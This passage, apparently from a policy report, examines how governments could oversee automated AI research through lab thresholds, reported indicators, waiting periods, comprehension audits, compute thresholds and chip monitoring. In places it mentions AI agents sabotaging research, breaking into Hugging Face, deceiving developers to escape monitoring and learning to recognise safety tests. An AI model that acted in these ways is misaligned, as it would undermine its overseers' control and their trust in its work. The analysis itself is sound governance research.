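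The thresholds are far apart. A company that produced new generations three times as fast as in 2024 would probably have passed Anthropic's doubling but would be well short of OpenAI's fivefold figure. The two companies measure speed differently, so the comparison is approximate.

Anthropic's doubling threshold is also harder to reach than it sounds. Progress must be twice as fast as the company would otherwise expect, and twice as fast as the best sustained rate from before AI contributed much. The trend must also seem likely to lead to greater acceleration. Anthropic revised this definition in April 2026 and again in July, when it made clear that a constant pace would not count. Suppose progress would have slowed from 10 points a year to 4 without AI, and AI keeps it at 10. AI then accounts for more than half of the progress, but the company has not crossed the threshold. The threshold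 is reasonable as a warning of an intelligence explosion, but people can lose their understanding of the research while its pace stays the same.

Anthropic admits that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". For example, METR was unsure whether the company had already crossed it in the summer.

Crossing the threshold does not oblige Anthropic to stop, either. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that under the original policy, the company promised to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level. Since the February 2026 rewrite, it promises a delay only if it has a clear lead and cannot yet argue convincingly that it has contained the catastrophic risk, or if all its competitors at that level can make such an argument and it cannot yet do so. Neither promise applies if a careless rival is close behind, though Anthropic writes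 that it would still strongly consider pausing. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal post about the rewrite, points out that the company could always revise its policy.

Another clause in Anthropic's policy comes closer to a rule on closed loops. It requires the company's risk reports to cover every internal model used for "large-scale, fully autonomous research", because the policy automatically counts such a model as posing significantly greater risks than earlier ones. The overnight laboratory could argue that its research is not fully autonomous because the manager signs off on it. The policy also gives Anthropic 30 days to publish an analysis after identifying such a model, and the laboratory would change its recipe 30 times in that period.

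Google DeepMind requires a risk review before it releases a model or puts it to high-risk internal use, but explicitly does not require one before further development. If the overnight laboratory belonged to Google, the company might have to review the agents that redesign the recipe, but it would not have to review the model they were building until it wanted to use that model.

At all three companies, employees decide whether their own company's model has crossed a line. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* criticises Google's policy for relying on internal judgement. *OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* objects that OpenAI never defines a superhuman research scientist or the safeguards OpenAI would need at the Critical level. GPT-5.5's safety documentation named outside evaluators for biology and hacking, but none for self-improvement.

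After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, outsiders asked whether the models had reached another of the company's thresholds, the Critical level for hacking. The answer may depend on technical details, such as whether a model can gain deep control of an operating system. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network argued in Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has* (2026) that if the incident did not count, OpenAI needed to explain how the threshold worked. A law could let independent evaluators decide, but they would need access to the company's internal models and a definition that did not change twice a year.

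### Reported indicators

A government could let the laboratory carry on but require it to report what it is doing. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes 14 indicators of how far companies have automated AI research and how this affects progress and oversight. Its main concern is the gap between the oversight that research needs and the oversight it gets. Automation could widen this gap, but it could also narrow it, because agents leave detailed logs and can free people to check the work.

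Four of the indicators would be especially useful at the overnight laboratory:

- **Permission lists** set out what AI systems may do with and without human approval. The laboratory's list would allow agents to rewrite the recipe but not to start training with it.
- **Time tracking** uses software to record how researchers divide their day. It might reveal that the manager spends 12 minutes on each recipe.
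- **Defect reviews** count the errors in a sample of AI-written work, along with how closely people had checked it and when they found each error.
- **Sabotage tests** measure how often the company's oversight catches deliberate sabotage by an AI system.

The permission list alone would make the laboratory look well supervised, but an inspector who also saw the 12 minutes and a growing number of errors that people found only after approval would conclude otherwise. Chan and colleagues recommend combining the indicators because no single one tracks automation or its effects perfectly.

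Headcount and spending are easier to verify but harder to interpret. As AI takes over more tasks, researchers may become more valuable for the tasks that remain, so a company could keep hiring until shortly before it needed no researchers. If chips make up a rising share of a company's spending, that could mean AI is replacing people, or only that the company has bought more chips.

Companies would collect most of the figures themselves. Some figures would reveal commercial secrets, so Chan and colleagues suggest that companies report them to governments in confidence, perhaps as totals for the whole industry. But industry totals could hide the company that a government most needs to find. If AI plays a crucial part in 20% of the high-stakes decisions at four companies and 95% at a fifth, the average is only 35%. IFP proposes that companies publish more of this information and that Congress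 require them to be transparent about how they manage the risks.

A company can also improve its figures by looking less carefully. Suppose its agents try to subvert research 40 times in one year and staff catch half the attempts. The next year the agents try 100 times and staff catch 15%. The reported number falls from 20 to 15, although the real number has more than doubled. Sabotage tests would help expose this, because experimenters know how many attempts they made. The tests would not measure how often agents attempt sabotage without being told to.

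Bodkin and colleagues object that nobody has established which values of these indicators should make a company stop. A law could set a threshold, for example by requiring an inspection if serious defects double within a year. The threshold would be somewhat arbitrary, and it would give the company a reason to classify fewer defects as serious.

### Waiting periods

A waiting period gives people some time before a new model starts working on its successor. Bodkin and colleagues cite an August 2026 proposal from the AI Futures Project for a mandatory waiting period and caps on the computing power companies use for capabilities research. Dario Amodei announced in November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, that Anthropic would try a voluntary version, waiting 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research.

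A two-week wait like this slows research only slightly, because the previous model keeps working. If the new model makes research 1.5 times as fast, work that takes the old model 14 days would take 9.3, so the company loses less than five days. The benefit depends mostly on what people do with the two weeks. They could test the new model thoroughly, or plant faults in its work to see whether reviewers notice. If they find a serious problem, they could keep the model out of research altogether.

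A fixed wait would matter more if research sped up. If each model had to wait 14 days before helping to build the next, a company could build at most 26 generations a year, however fast its agents worked. The wait would leave at least some time to check each generation.

The rule would hardly affect the overnight laboratory, where the same agents work on the recipe every night. The wait would apply only when the company replaced them with a new model, and the company might call the replacement an update to avoid the wait. It could also put the new model to work immediately on research that it described as safety research but that also improved capabilities. An inspector would need access to the usage logs and a clear definition of a new model.

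At the same time, Anthropic announced a separate delay of at least six weeks to the pretraining of its next model. The AI Futures Project estimated that this would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, roughly 6% of the six weeks. One likely reason is that Anthropic's smaller experiments continue during the delay and its rivals can carry on as before. The estimate does not cover the 14-day wait.

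### Comprehension audits

None of these rules directly tests whether the manager understands the recipe. Bodkin and colleagues propose testing this with a comprehension audit, in which independent auditors examine whether the people responsible for a piece of AI research can explain it without help from AI.

The auditors would work inside the company for months, with access to its code, documents and experiment records. They would select contributions, which are pieces of work with their own purpose, such as a new training recipe, a finished experiment or an added dataset. One contribution may include hundreds of code changes or agent runs. Whoever directed the work and accepted the result would be responsible for all of it, however much AI did.

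Auditors choose some contributions at random and others because they are important, unusual or suspicious. A team that submits three times as much code while its reviewers write fewer comments per line would attract attention. The auditors prepare without telling the team. They may use AI to learn about the work, but they have to understand it well enough to lead the discussion themselves. They then call a meeting at short notice, so that nobody has time to catch up on what they should already know.

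The meeting is like a doctoral oral exam and lasts up to about 90 minutes. The contributors explain what the work does, why they designed it that way, what it depends on and how it can fail. They may use software, including AI, to find and display files, but not to analyse the work or compose answers. If they learned something only after approving the work, they must say so. No one person has to know everything, as long as someone can answer questions about each important aspect.

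How much they need to know depends on the subject:

| Depth | Subjects | What the contributors must be able to do |
|---|---|---|
| Deep understanding | Design, behaviour of the code, research process | Explain in detail and justify the main decisions |
| Familiarity | Main findings, analysis of results | Describe the results, how the team got them and any anomalies |
| Limited | Inner workings of the model, root causes of its behaviour | Match what the rest of the field knows |

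A team passes if its understanding is adequate in every area the auditors examine. It gets a conditional pass, with a deadline for improvement, if it has a gap in a less important area or if an expert has recently left. It fails if there is even one critical area that nobody understands.

Auditors grade the team's understanding, not the quality of its research. In one of the paper's fictional cases, an engineer sees a benchmark score swing by six points, runs the test again, gets a normal result and reports only that one. The engineer cannot say what caused the swing and, when pressed, cannot justify leaving out the first run. The team still passes, with advice to be more rigorous, because the engineer can describe what happened, what might explain it and what remains unresolved. Grading this way gives people less reason to hide mistakes, but a pass is not evidence that the work is sound.

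After a failure, the contributors stop developing the work, and the company pauses the release of every system that depends on it, including for internal use. The pause lasts until the auditors verify that the team has closed the gap. A department that fails repeatedly can lose its authority to release anything and be required to withdraw earlier releases. The same restrictions apply if the meeting is not held in time, and they stay in force during an appeal. The company may not discipline individuals for failing, because fear of punishment would encourage them to bluff.

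The pause on internal use is especially important for a closed or nearly closed loop. In the overnight laboratory, each recipe builds on the previous one, so pausing Tuesday's recipe after a failed audit would also stop Wednesday's.

### How many audits would be enough

Suppose a fraction p of a company's contributions would fail an audit. A contribution chosen at random then passes with probability 1 − p. If auditors choose n contributions independently, all of them pass with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The chance of finding at least one failure is therefore

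1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

Setting this equal to a desired chance of detection, D, and solving for n gives

n = ln(1 − D) / ln(1 − p).

| Share of contributions that would fail | Random audits needed for a 99% chance of finding one | Chance that 17 random audits find one |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 17 | 99% |
| 10% | 44 | 83% |
| 5% | 90 | 58% |
| 1% | 459 | 16% |
| 0.1% | 4,603 | 1.7% |

Bodkin and colleagues consider 17 audits a quarter a modest budget. That is enough to detect whether a company has broadly lost track of its own research, which is their main concern. A clean result is much less reassuring, because if one contribution in 20 would fail an audit, 17 random audits would still find no failures 42% of the time.

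The formula also assumes that auditors recognise every failure. If 25% of contributions contain a failure and auditors miss half of them, each audit has only a 12.5% chance of finding one. The chance that 17 audits find at least one failure drops from 99% to 90%.

Detecting a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 through random audits would take far too much of auditors' time. Bodkin and colleagues estimate that a pilot of 22 audits would take about 1,000 hours, or some 45 hours per audit. At that rate, the 4,600 audits needed would keep about 100 auditors busy for a year. Few people have the necessary expertise, and few of them are independent of the companies.

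The number of audits matters less if the most dangerous work forms a small group. The overnight laboratory produces only 365 recipes a year. Auditing them all would take eight or nine full-time auditors, a small expense for a company that trains frontier models. A law could therefore require audits of every change to the main training run and of a random sample of everything else.

Auditors can also use warning signs to decide where to look. If 1 in 50 of the contributions they select would fail, instead of 1 in 1,000, they need 228 audits for a 99% chance of finding a failure. But a rare flaw may come with no warning sign, particularly if nobody has seen that kind of flaw before.

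Even an audit of every recipe could miss a serious flaw. The manager might accurately explain what data the agents added, why they added it and how the scores changed, without knowing that some of the data teaches the model to recognise safety tests. She would still pass the audit, because nobody else in the field would have known either. Finding such a flaw requires testing the trained model and testing whether the company can catch planted faults.

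Random audits may still improve work that auditors never examine, because people who expect questions tend to check their work more carefully. If a company produces 400 contributions a quarter and auditors examine 17 of them, a team responsible for ten contributions a quarter has an 82% chance of at least one audit within a year.

### What the overnight laboratory would have to change

With audits in force, the manager could no longer rely on her two-page summary. If a researcher needs three days to understand one night's changes well enough to answer for them, one person could not keep up with a new recipe every day. Three people could take turns, but since each recipe builds on the last, they would also have to follow one another's work. The company might change the recipe only once a week, or tell the agents to make simpler changes. Audits would in effect limit the loop to the speed at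 which people can understand it, without any official having to choose that speed.

A law could combine audits with a capability trigger that determines which companies it covers and a permission list that names the person responsible for each kind of change. It would have to make somebody answerable even for changes that nobody approved. Otherwise a company could escape the audits by closing the loop completely, so that no manager signs off on changes.

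Staff might try to pass the audit by memorising an explanation written by an AI system. Short notice and unscripted follow-up questions make this difficult. Staff who learned the explanation well enough to answer whatever the auditors asked would more or less understand the work, though later than they should have.

The auditors' independence is a bigger problem. An auditing firm that depends on a company for income or access has a reason to pass that company's teams, and there are only a few leading AI companies to audit. Bodkin and colleagues consider mandatory audits a strong protection when the company does not choose the auditor. Anthropic and OpenAI have agreed to admit outside evaluators with access similar to an employee's, but neither has agreed to let them test what its staff understand.

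The grading is also untested. Two auditors might easily disagree about whether a gap in someone's knowledge is critical, and a company facing a costly pause would argue about it. Bodkin and colleagues propose a three-month pilot without penalties, in which auditors would grade each team separately before comparing grades, with a target of at least 90% agreement. If every team passed, the pilot would not show whether the staff understood their work or the audit was too easy.

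Audits could also make the manager a scapegoat for a process she could not realistically control. Bodkin and colleagues try to prevent this by making the team and its executives jointly responsible. Auditors would need to ask who decided that the laboratory should adopt a new recipe every day.

A company could still hide an entire project from its auditors. Bodkin and colleagues think this would be difficult at the frontier, because such research needs so much computing power that the company's own managers would want to know what was using it. An auditor who could check how the company uses its chips would also have a good chance of noticing the project.

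## How closed-loop rules compare with compute thresholds

Most laws on frontier AI use compute thresholds, which apply legal duties to models trained with more than a set number of computing operations. Current thresholds do not limit how much compute a company may use, and they apply whether people or AI systems do the research. But they already cover the companies most likely to close the loop, and outsiders can check a company's use of chips more easily than they can check whether a manager understands the research.

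### Why lawmakers chose training compute

A developer can estimate a model's training compute before training starts. The formula is C ≈ 6 × N × D, where C is compute in FLOP, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. A model with 500 billion parameters and 40 trillion tokens needs about 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, so its developer knows months ahead that it will pass a threshold of 10²⁶. A model with 7 billion parameters and 2 trillion tokens needs less than a thousandth as much compute. A rule based on what a model can do gives less warning, because developers can't test the model before training starts.

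*The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, a law journal article, lists several other advantages. Training a leading model requires a great deal of computing power, and the amount used is an objective number that others can verify afterwards. Computing power also costs so much that a high threshold leaves out small companies, universities and hobbyists.

More compute usually produces a more capable model, though the relationship is loose. A model's prediction error falls smoothly as training compute rises, but practical abilities can appear suddenly. Early versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 could barely do arithmetic, but the ability improved sharply at about 2 × 10²² FLOP of training compute. The article therefore recommends using a compute threshold to select models for closer examination.

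The United States introduced the first such threshold in an October 2023 executive order, which President Trump revoked in January 2025. Ansari (2026) explains in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* that the order also covered large computing clusters. One criterion for clusters was a capacity of more than 10²⁰ operations a second, enough to perform 10²⁶ operations in about 12 days at full speed. Thresholds in later laws have mostly applied to models rather than clusters.

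### The thresholds in law

| Law | Threshold | Status | Main duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | More than 10²⁵ FLOP | Duties since August 2025, enforceable from August 2026 | Assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents |
| California's SB 53 | More than 10²⁶ operations | In force | Publish a report with each new model, report critical incidents within 15 days |
| New York's RAISE Act | More than 10²⁶ operations | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Much the same, but with 72 hours to report incidents |

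Under Article 51 of the EU AI Act, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP is presumed to have "high impact capabilities" and therefore to pose systemic risk, meaning a risk of large-scale harm to the EU's market, public safety or fundamental rights. The European Commission can also put an equally capable model below the threshold in this category, and it can change the threshold as algorithms and chips improve.

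California's compute threshold counts the original training run and any later fine-tuning or reinforcement learning, according to AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). Developers with annual revenue above $500 million have the heaviest duties. They must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, follow it, and regularly send the state a summary of their assessments of the risks from internal use.

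New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and an amendment to it in March 2026 (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*). The amendment copies California's compute and revenue figures (New York State Senate, *An Act to amend the general business law*, 2026). The law takes effect in 2027 (New York State Senate, *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, 2026).

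Illinois followed in July 2026 with the first state law to require annual independent audits (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The audits begin in 2028 (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026) and will check whether a developer complies with the law. A company could pass without a comprehension audit, which would test what its researchers understand.

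A Senate draft bill would override all three state laws, give AI companies a duty of care, and let the federal government block unsafe models (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*).

### How a loop could stay below the threshold

Better algorithms reduce the compute needed for a given ability. If the amount halves every h months, it falls to a tenth after

t = h × log₂(10) ≈ 3.3 × h months.

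An ability that first required 10²⁶ FLOP, the American threshold, would then require 10²⁵, the European one.

| Halving time | Basis | Time to fall from 10²⁶ to 10²⁵ FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 9 months | The figure in *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* | 30 months |
| 8 months | A 2024 estimate | 27 months |
| 4.5 months | The recent pace used earlier to model an intelligence explosion | 15 months |
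| 2 weeks | Ten times the recent pace | 6 or 7 weeks |

A legislature can revise a compute threshold every 27 months, but it could hardly do so every seven weeks. If a closed loop sped up research, the threshold would therefore go out of date fastest when the law was most needed.

The European threshold also covers more models over time, because frontier training compute has grown about fourfold a year. At that rate, it goes from 10²⁵ to 10²⁶ FLOP in 20 months. In April, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that tens of models would probably pass the threshold within months. France and Germany had already pushed to raise it to ease the burden on their own companies (Bertuzzi, 2025, *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold*). A higher threshold would spare ordinary models that use a lot of compute,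 but it would also miss more of the efficient models that can do dangerous things with less.

Post-training can add abilities with a small fraction of the compute used in pretraining. Suppose pretraining takes 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP and a closed loop then uses another 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP to improve the model's research skills. The total is 9.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is still below California's threshold, even if the model has become much better at AI research.

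Compute thresholds can miss small experiments. A loop might run 1,000 experiments of 10²³ FLOP each to find a better training method. Together they use 10²⁶ FLOP, but each uses only a hundredth of the European threshold. Estimates of training compute usually cover only the final run, not earlier tests. The EU counts compute spent on improving the model itself, such as by generating synthetic training data, but it is much less clear whether the EU would count failed experiments on other models.

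Running the agents also takes a lot of computing power, most of which doesn't count towards a training threshold. Chan and colleagues estimated that OpenAI could generate about 10¹³ tokens a day. If each token came from a model that used 100 billion parameters, at two operations per parameter, the total would be 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP a day. In 50 days, the agents would use as much compute as a 10²⁶ FLOP training run, but none of it would count towards any model's total unless the company trained a model on their output.

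These gaps matter more for smaller developers that could use efficient methods to automate research than for a company whose models already exceed the compute threshold, because the law covers that company anyway. The revenue threshold creates a similar gap. A well-funded start-up that trained a model above 10²⁶ FLOP, used it only for research and sold nothing would escape California's duties on internal use.

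### Models that never leave the company

California and New York define deployment as making a model available to a third party. A company can therefore use a new model to build its successor for months before having to publish a report. *Internal deployment in the AI Act* (Pistillo, 2026) notes that OpenAI had GPT-4 for six months before releasing it, and that METR more recently found internal models to be about two months ahead of public ones. If progress were ten times faster, two months would bring as much of it as 20 months do today.

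The duties on internal use are supposed to fill this gap. A large developer must describe how it manages catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around its overseers. It must also review its safeguards before using a model "extensively" inside the company. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) points out that neither state defines "extensively". The term could refer to how many people use the model, how long they use it or how much the company relies on its work.

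The states also receive summaries, normally every three months, rather than the underlying test results. Kwon and Casper describe a system that a company assesses in January and then fine-tunes every day in February. The system may be very different by March, but the company decides which changes are large enough to disclose. The overnight laboratory, where a manager approves a new training recipe each morning, would adopt about 90 recipes between summaries.

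Self-reporting still has some value, because both laws forbid materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, including lies in a summary. But they allow statements made reasonably and in good faith, so a company would not face a penalty for a manager's honest misunderstanding of the research.

Neither state's definition of catastrophe covers a gradual loss of practical control. The risk must involve death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The model must also have helped with a weapon of mass destruction, committed a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evaded control. The director with a working switch might understand nothing about her laboratory's research without having a catastrophe to report under either state's definition.

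Most incidents that companies must report also involve death, injury or a catastrophe of this kind. The exception is when a model deceives its developer to escape monitoring, but only if the deception shows a materially higher catastrophic risk and did not happen in a test designed to provoke it. These conditions help explain why IFP concluded that neither law would have required OpenAI to disclose its July incident.

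It is unclear whether the EU's AI Act covers internal models. Pistillo thinks it arguably does, because the Act applies when a company puts an AI system into service, including "for own use in the Union". A general-purpose model counts as on the market once its developer builds it into such a system. Research agents need software that lets them run code and start experiments, so they would usually qualify.

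The Act exempts systems developed and used solely for scientific research. To interpret this exemption, Pistillo looks at EU chemicals law, which separates small, controlled scientific experiments from research to develop a product. By analogy, a small model trained to deceive so that researchers could study deception might be exempt, while agents building the next commercial model would not be. He concedes that the comparison has limits, because some scientific projects are enormous, like CERN's particle collider, and discoveries from pure research can end up in products.

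Companies have a better objection, which is that the Act's duties for models may not cover their research agents. The Act's explanatory text says these duties should not apply to purely internal processes that are not essential for providing a product or service to others and do not affect people's rights. A regulator could reply that the agents are essential because the company uses them to build the next model it will sell.

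Even on Pistillo's reading, the Act arguably does not cover research on a model before the company puts it into service. If staff in Europe used the agents at the overnight laboratory, the Act would probably apply to those agents, but not yet to the model the agents were improving. An American company might avoid coverage of the agents too by keeping both them and their output out of Europe.

If the Act applies, it could be quite useful for overseeing automated research. The EU's Code of Practice, which companies can sign to show how they will meet their duties, lists the ability to automate AI research as a source of systemic risk. Signatories would have to test their internal models for it. Kwon and Casper think regulators would otherwise see little more than a company's general description of its safety process, because detailed reports are due only when a model reaches the market. Under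 Pistillo's reading, many internal models would count as being on the market, so companies would owe detailed reports on them too.

Officials may struggle to find models that companies use only internally. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a federal bill from September 2025, would let officials demand code, data and model parameters from developers. But they would need to know whom to ask, and they might have no reason to ask a company that never released its model. The bill's main penalty, a ban on releasing noncompliant models, would also have little effect on a company that didn't plan to release one. New York's law requires large developers to register with the state, so officials know which companies to watch but not which models those companies are running.

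### The two targets side by side

Suppose one laboratory trains a model with 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, and its researchers can explain every important decision. Another runs a closed loop with models trained with 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and nobody there follows the research. A threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP covers only the first laboratory, even though people are more likely to lose practical control at the second. A rule on closed loops covers only the second.

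| Criterion | Compute threshold | Rule on closed loops |
|---|---|---|
| Closeness to the harm | Measures a rough cause of ability, whoever controls the research | Measures whether people do necessary steps, whether or not they understand them |
| Clarity | One number, with disputes about which runs count | Disputes about what counts as a necessary human step |
| Checks from outside | Chip, power and billing records provide evidence | Inspectors need access to staff, code and logs |
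| Evasion | Use more efficient methods or many small runs | Add an empty approval step |
| Ageing | Better algorithms can undermine it within a few years | The definition can last, but human steps can become empty |
| Burden on harmless work | Spares small projects but covers every large model | Covers trivial loops unless the law exempts them |
| Timing | Can apply before training starts | Can apply when people leave the research, perhaps too late to prepare |

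From January 2027, a California state department must recommend each year whether to update the law's definitions. It has to consider whether developers can tell in advance whether the law covers them, whether this is simple to determine, and whether outsiders can verify it. A closed-loop rule does worse than a compute threshold on all three. On the first, for example, a company may not know when it starts a project how much of the work AI will eventually do.

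Criteria such as ease of verification matter only after lawmakers have chosen a harm to prevent. They could easily verify the weight of a laboratory's computers, for example, but weight has no bearing on who controls the research. Training compute is much more relevant, because more of it tends to produce more capable models, which can do more of the research, but it is still a poor measure of who controls that research.

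The compute number is also less exact than it looks. Ansari found that governments rely on figures companies report themselves, and *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* notes that there is no agreed way to measure training compute. For instance, when a company trains a small model on a large model's answers, regulators have to decide how much of the large model's compute to count. Such disputes are easier to settle than disputes about whether human approval is meaningful, because the parties can at least argue over recorded operations.

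### The case for limiting compute instead

The strongest argument for compute thresholds is that fully automated research would need chips, both to run millions of AI researchers and to test their ideas. Compute is an imperfect guide to danger, but a government that limited the chips would limit the research whoever was directing it. The government would not have to decide whether a manager's approval was meaningful, and a company could not avoid the limit by hiring someone to give nominal approval.

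A compute threshold would make an agreement between rivals easier to check. A company can conceal how much its researchers understand, but it is harder to hide the buildings, power and specialised chips that a large data centre needs. Ansari describes compute as detectable and quantifiable, and as something governments can withhold because few suppliers make the most advanced chips. A company that would slow down if its rivals did might trust a count of a rival's chips more than the rival's account of how it supervises its AI agents.

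The existing compute thresholds don't limit the size of training runs, because a developer that meets its duties can train as large a model as it likes. A cap on the total compute used for AI research, including experiments and the agents that run them, would be a real limit. The AI Futures Project's August 2026 proposal for caps on capabilities research is closer to this than any current law.

How much a cap would slow the loop depends on how far it cuts computing power. The earlier model of an intelligence explosion assumed a fixed supply of chips, so freezing that supply would not change its forecast. A freeze would only prevent the further acceleration that new chips could bring. If a cap instead left a company with a quarter of its chips, the company could run a quarter as many AI researchers at each level of software quality. If λ is 1, every stage of progress would then take four times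 as long. Software the loop would have reached in 23 months would take 92 months, or more than seven years. If λ is 0.5, so that AI researchers duplicate more of one another's work, each stage would take only twice as long.

Having seven years instead of two would help greatly if people used the time to understand the research. But if r is above 1, progress in this model would still accelerate, only later. The cap would also weaken as software improved. If efficiency doubles every 4.5 months, the same number of operations does more than six times as much after a year. To hold effective research power constant, regulators would have to cut the cap by about 84% every year, and companies would oppose each cut.

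If AI researchers need large experiments, as Whitfill and Wu's second estimate implies, a cap could work much better than this, because it would directly limit how many ideas a company could test. If their first estimate is right, the cap would also have to cover the computing power that the agents themselves use.

A total cap would also restrict harmless work, because the chips that run research agents can also be used to answer customers' questions, help doctors or forecast the weather. Capping only capabilities research avoids this but brings back the problem of definitions. Someone must decide what each job is for, and a company could label its capabilities research as safety research. Inspectors would then need the same code and logs that a closed-loop rule requires, although they would have fewer disputed jobs to examine if they started with the largest.

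### What data centres and chips can reveal

Ansari reviewed 20 hardware mechanisms for monitoring computing, verifying companies' claims or enforcing limits, and rated how close each is to working. The mechanisms most useful for an international treaty were the least developed.

Cloud companies already keep billing records that show which chips a customer used, for how long, and how the chips were connected. These records could reveal many large training runs today. The records would not cover a developer's own data centre, and a customer could divide a run among several cloud companies to make it look smaller.

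Software can also recognise AI training from its pattern of power use, network traffic and chip activity. In one set of tests it was 95% accurate across ten kinds of model, but a regulator would still get many false alarms. If 100 of 10,000 computing jobs are AI training and the software is right 95% of the time about both kinds of job, it flags 95 training jobs and 495 others, so fewer than one in six flagged jobs is AI training. The tests also assumed that customers were cooperating, and nobody has systematically tested the software against people who disguise their work.

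The size of a data centre is harder to hide from power meters. A large training run draws a lot of electricity steadily for weeks, and infrared images can reveal heat from an undeclared site. But climate simulations and other scientific computing can look similar, and no published study has measured how often power monitoring would misclassify them as AI training.

A meter built into each chip could count operations directly. In one design, small security blocks use up an allowance as the chip works, and the chip stops when the allowance runs out. Each block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would take up about 0.5% of the transistors on an Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip. The H100 already has counters for operations and data traffic, but Nvidia designed them to find faults, not to prevent cheating by the chip's owner.

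Ansari cites an estimate that chip companies would need between 18 months and four years to develop secure meters and another four years to get them into enough data centres. If they began in January 2027, secure meters would be in wide use between mid-2032 and 2035. OpenAI aims to have its automated researcher by March 2028. Governments that want to limit research compute before then will have to rely mainly on records, inspections and power meters.

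Ansari argues that a treaty only needs chips that reveal tampering, not chips that prevent it. Nuclear inspectors use a similar standard. This standard suits countries that distrust each other, because a country is less likely to cheat if its rivals will probably find out in time to respond.

None of these tools can show whether people control the research. A training run looks the same on a power meter whether a team planned it for months or an agent started it overnight. For a closed-loop rule, hardware monitoring is most useful for finding work that a company has left out of its reports. If a company declares projects that account for 60% of its computing power, and its meters show 95% in use, an auditor can ask what the company is doing with the other 35%.

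### Limits on what models can do

One weakness of compute thresholds is that they can underestimate the ability of more efficient models. Measuring ability directly would avoid this. A law could prohibit companies from exceeding a set level of ability until they show that they have adequate safeguards. A simple measure would be perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts text.

If a model gives the correct token at each of T positions a probability of pₜ, then

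perplexity = exp(−(1/T) × Σ ln pₜ).

Suppose a text has two tokens, and a model gave the correct ones probabilities of 1/4 and 1/16. The model's perplexity on the text is 8, the same as if it had chosen among eight equally likely tokens each time. Better models have lower perplexity, so a limit would set a minimum perplexity, and companies could go below it only if they showed that they had the safeguards.

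Perplexity is attractive for some of the same reasons as compute. It is a single number, it is quick to calculate, and outsiders could verify it if they had access to the model and to test text that the developer had not used in training. It also reflects improvements in data and algorithms, which compute does not measure. A developer could estimate it in advance from smaller models, because prediction error falls fairly smoothly with scale.

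But much of what makes a model useful for research does not show up in its perplexity. A company at the limit could use reinforcement learning to train its model to finish long research tasks without lowering its perplexity. A perplexity limit could therefore easily have missed the reasoning models of 2024, which brought the one clear acceleration in Epoch AI's data. A company could also train a model to predict the test text badly while keeping its ability to write code.

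Tests of actual research would measure the danger more directly. An evaluator could measure how well a model invents training methods, judges its own results or completes a project without help. But METR's estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol varied more than twentyfold depending on how METR scored cheating, so whether a model exceeded a legal limit on such a score could depend on that choice. The tests also take much longer than calculating perplexity, and they can become too easy within months.

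Any limit on a single model's ability also doesn't account for how a company uses the model. A company could meet the limit and still have a closed loop if thousands of copies of a permitted model shared results, ran experiments day and night and adopted changes without human involvement. A more capable model held in reserve, or used only under close supervision, could exceed the limit without taking any research away from people.

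### Covering the developer as well as the model

A law could avoid some of these gaps by setting its threshold by all the compute a developer uses in a year instead of the compute used for one model. That total would include the compute used by the 1,000 small experiments and by the agents that proposed them. The 2023 executive order is a partial precedent, because it covered computing clusters based on their capacity. An annual threshold would also cover the start-up that sells nothing, unless the law added a revenue test.

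This total would determine only which companies the law covered. Covered companies would have to report who does each step of their AI research, test their most capable internal models and admit independent auditors. Programs such as autoresearch would be exempt because their developers use so little computing power, and a large developer would gain nothing by dividing its research into small runs. The annual threshold would still become outdated as algorithms improved, but it could initially be set well below what the leading companies use, so they would not escape the law by becoming a little more efficient.

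The threshold could also trigger different duties at different stages. A developer can estimate a training run's compute in advance, so it would notify the regulator before starting a large one. If tests then showed that the new model could take over more of the research, comprehension audits would begin before the developer gave it that work. If staff could not explain a change, the developer would have to pause the work that depended on it. Auditors could use power and chip records to check that the work had stopped.

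The main drawback is that a regulator would need several kinds of expertise and much more access than current state laws provide. Lawmakers could begin with the parts that already work, such as registration, billing records and reports on internal use, and add hardware meters later. From January 2027, California could consider an annual total when it reviews its definitions each year, but it would need a new law to impose duties to report on the research process or admit comprehension auditors.
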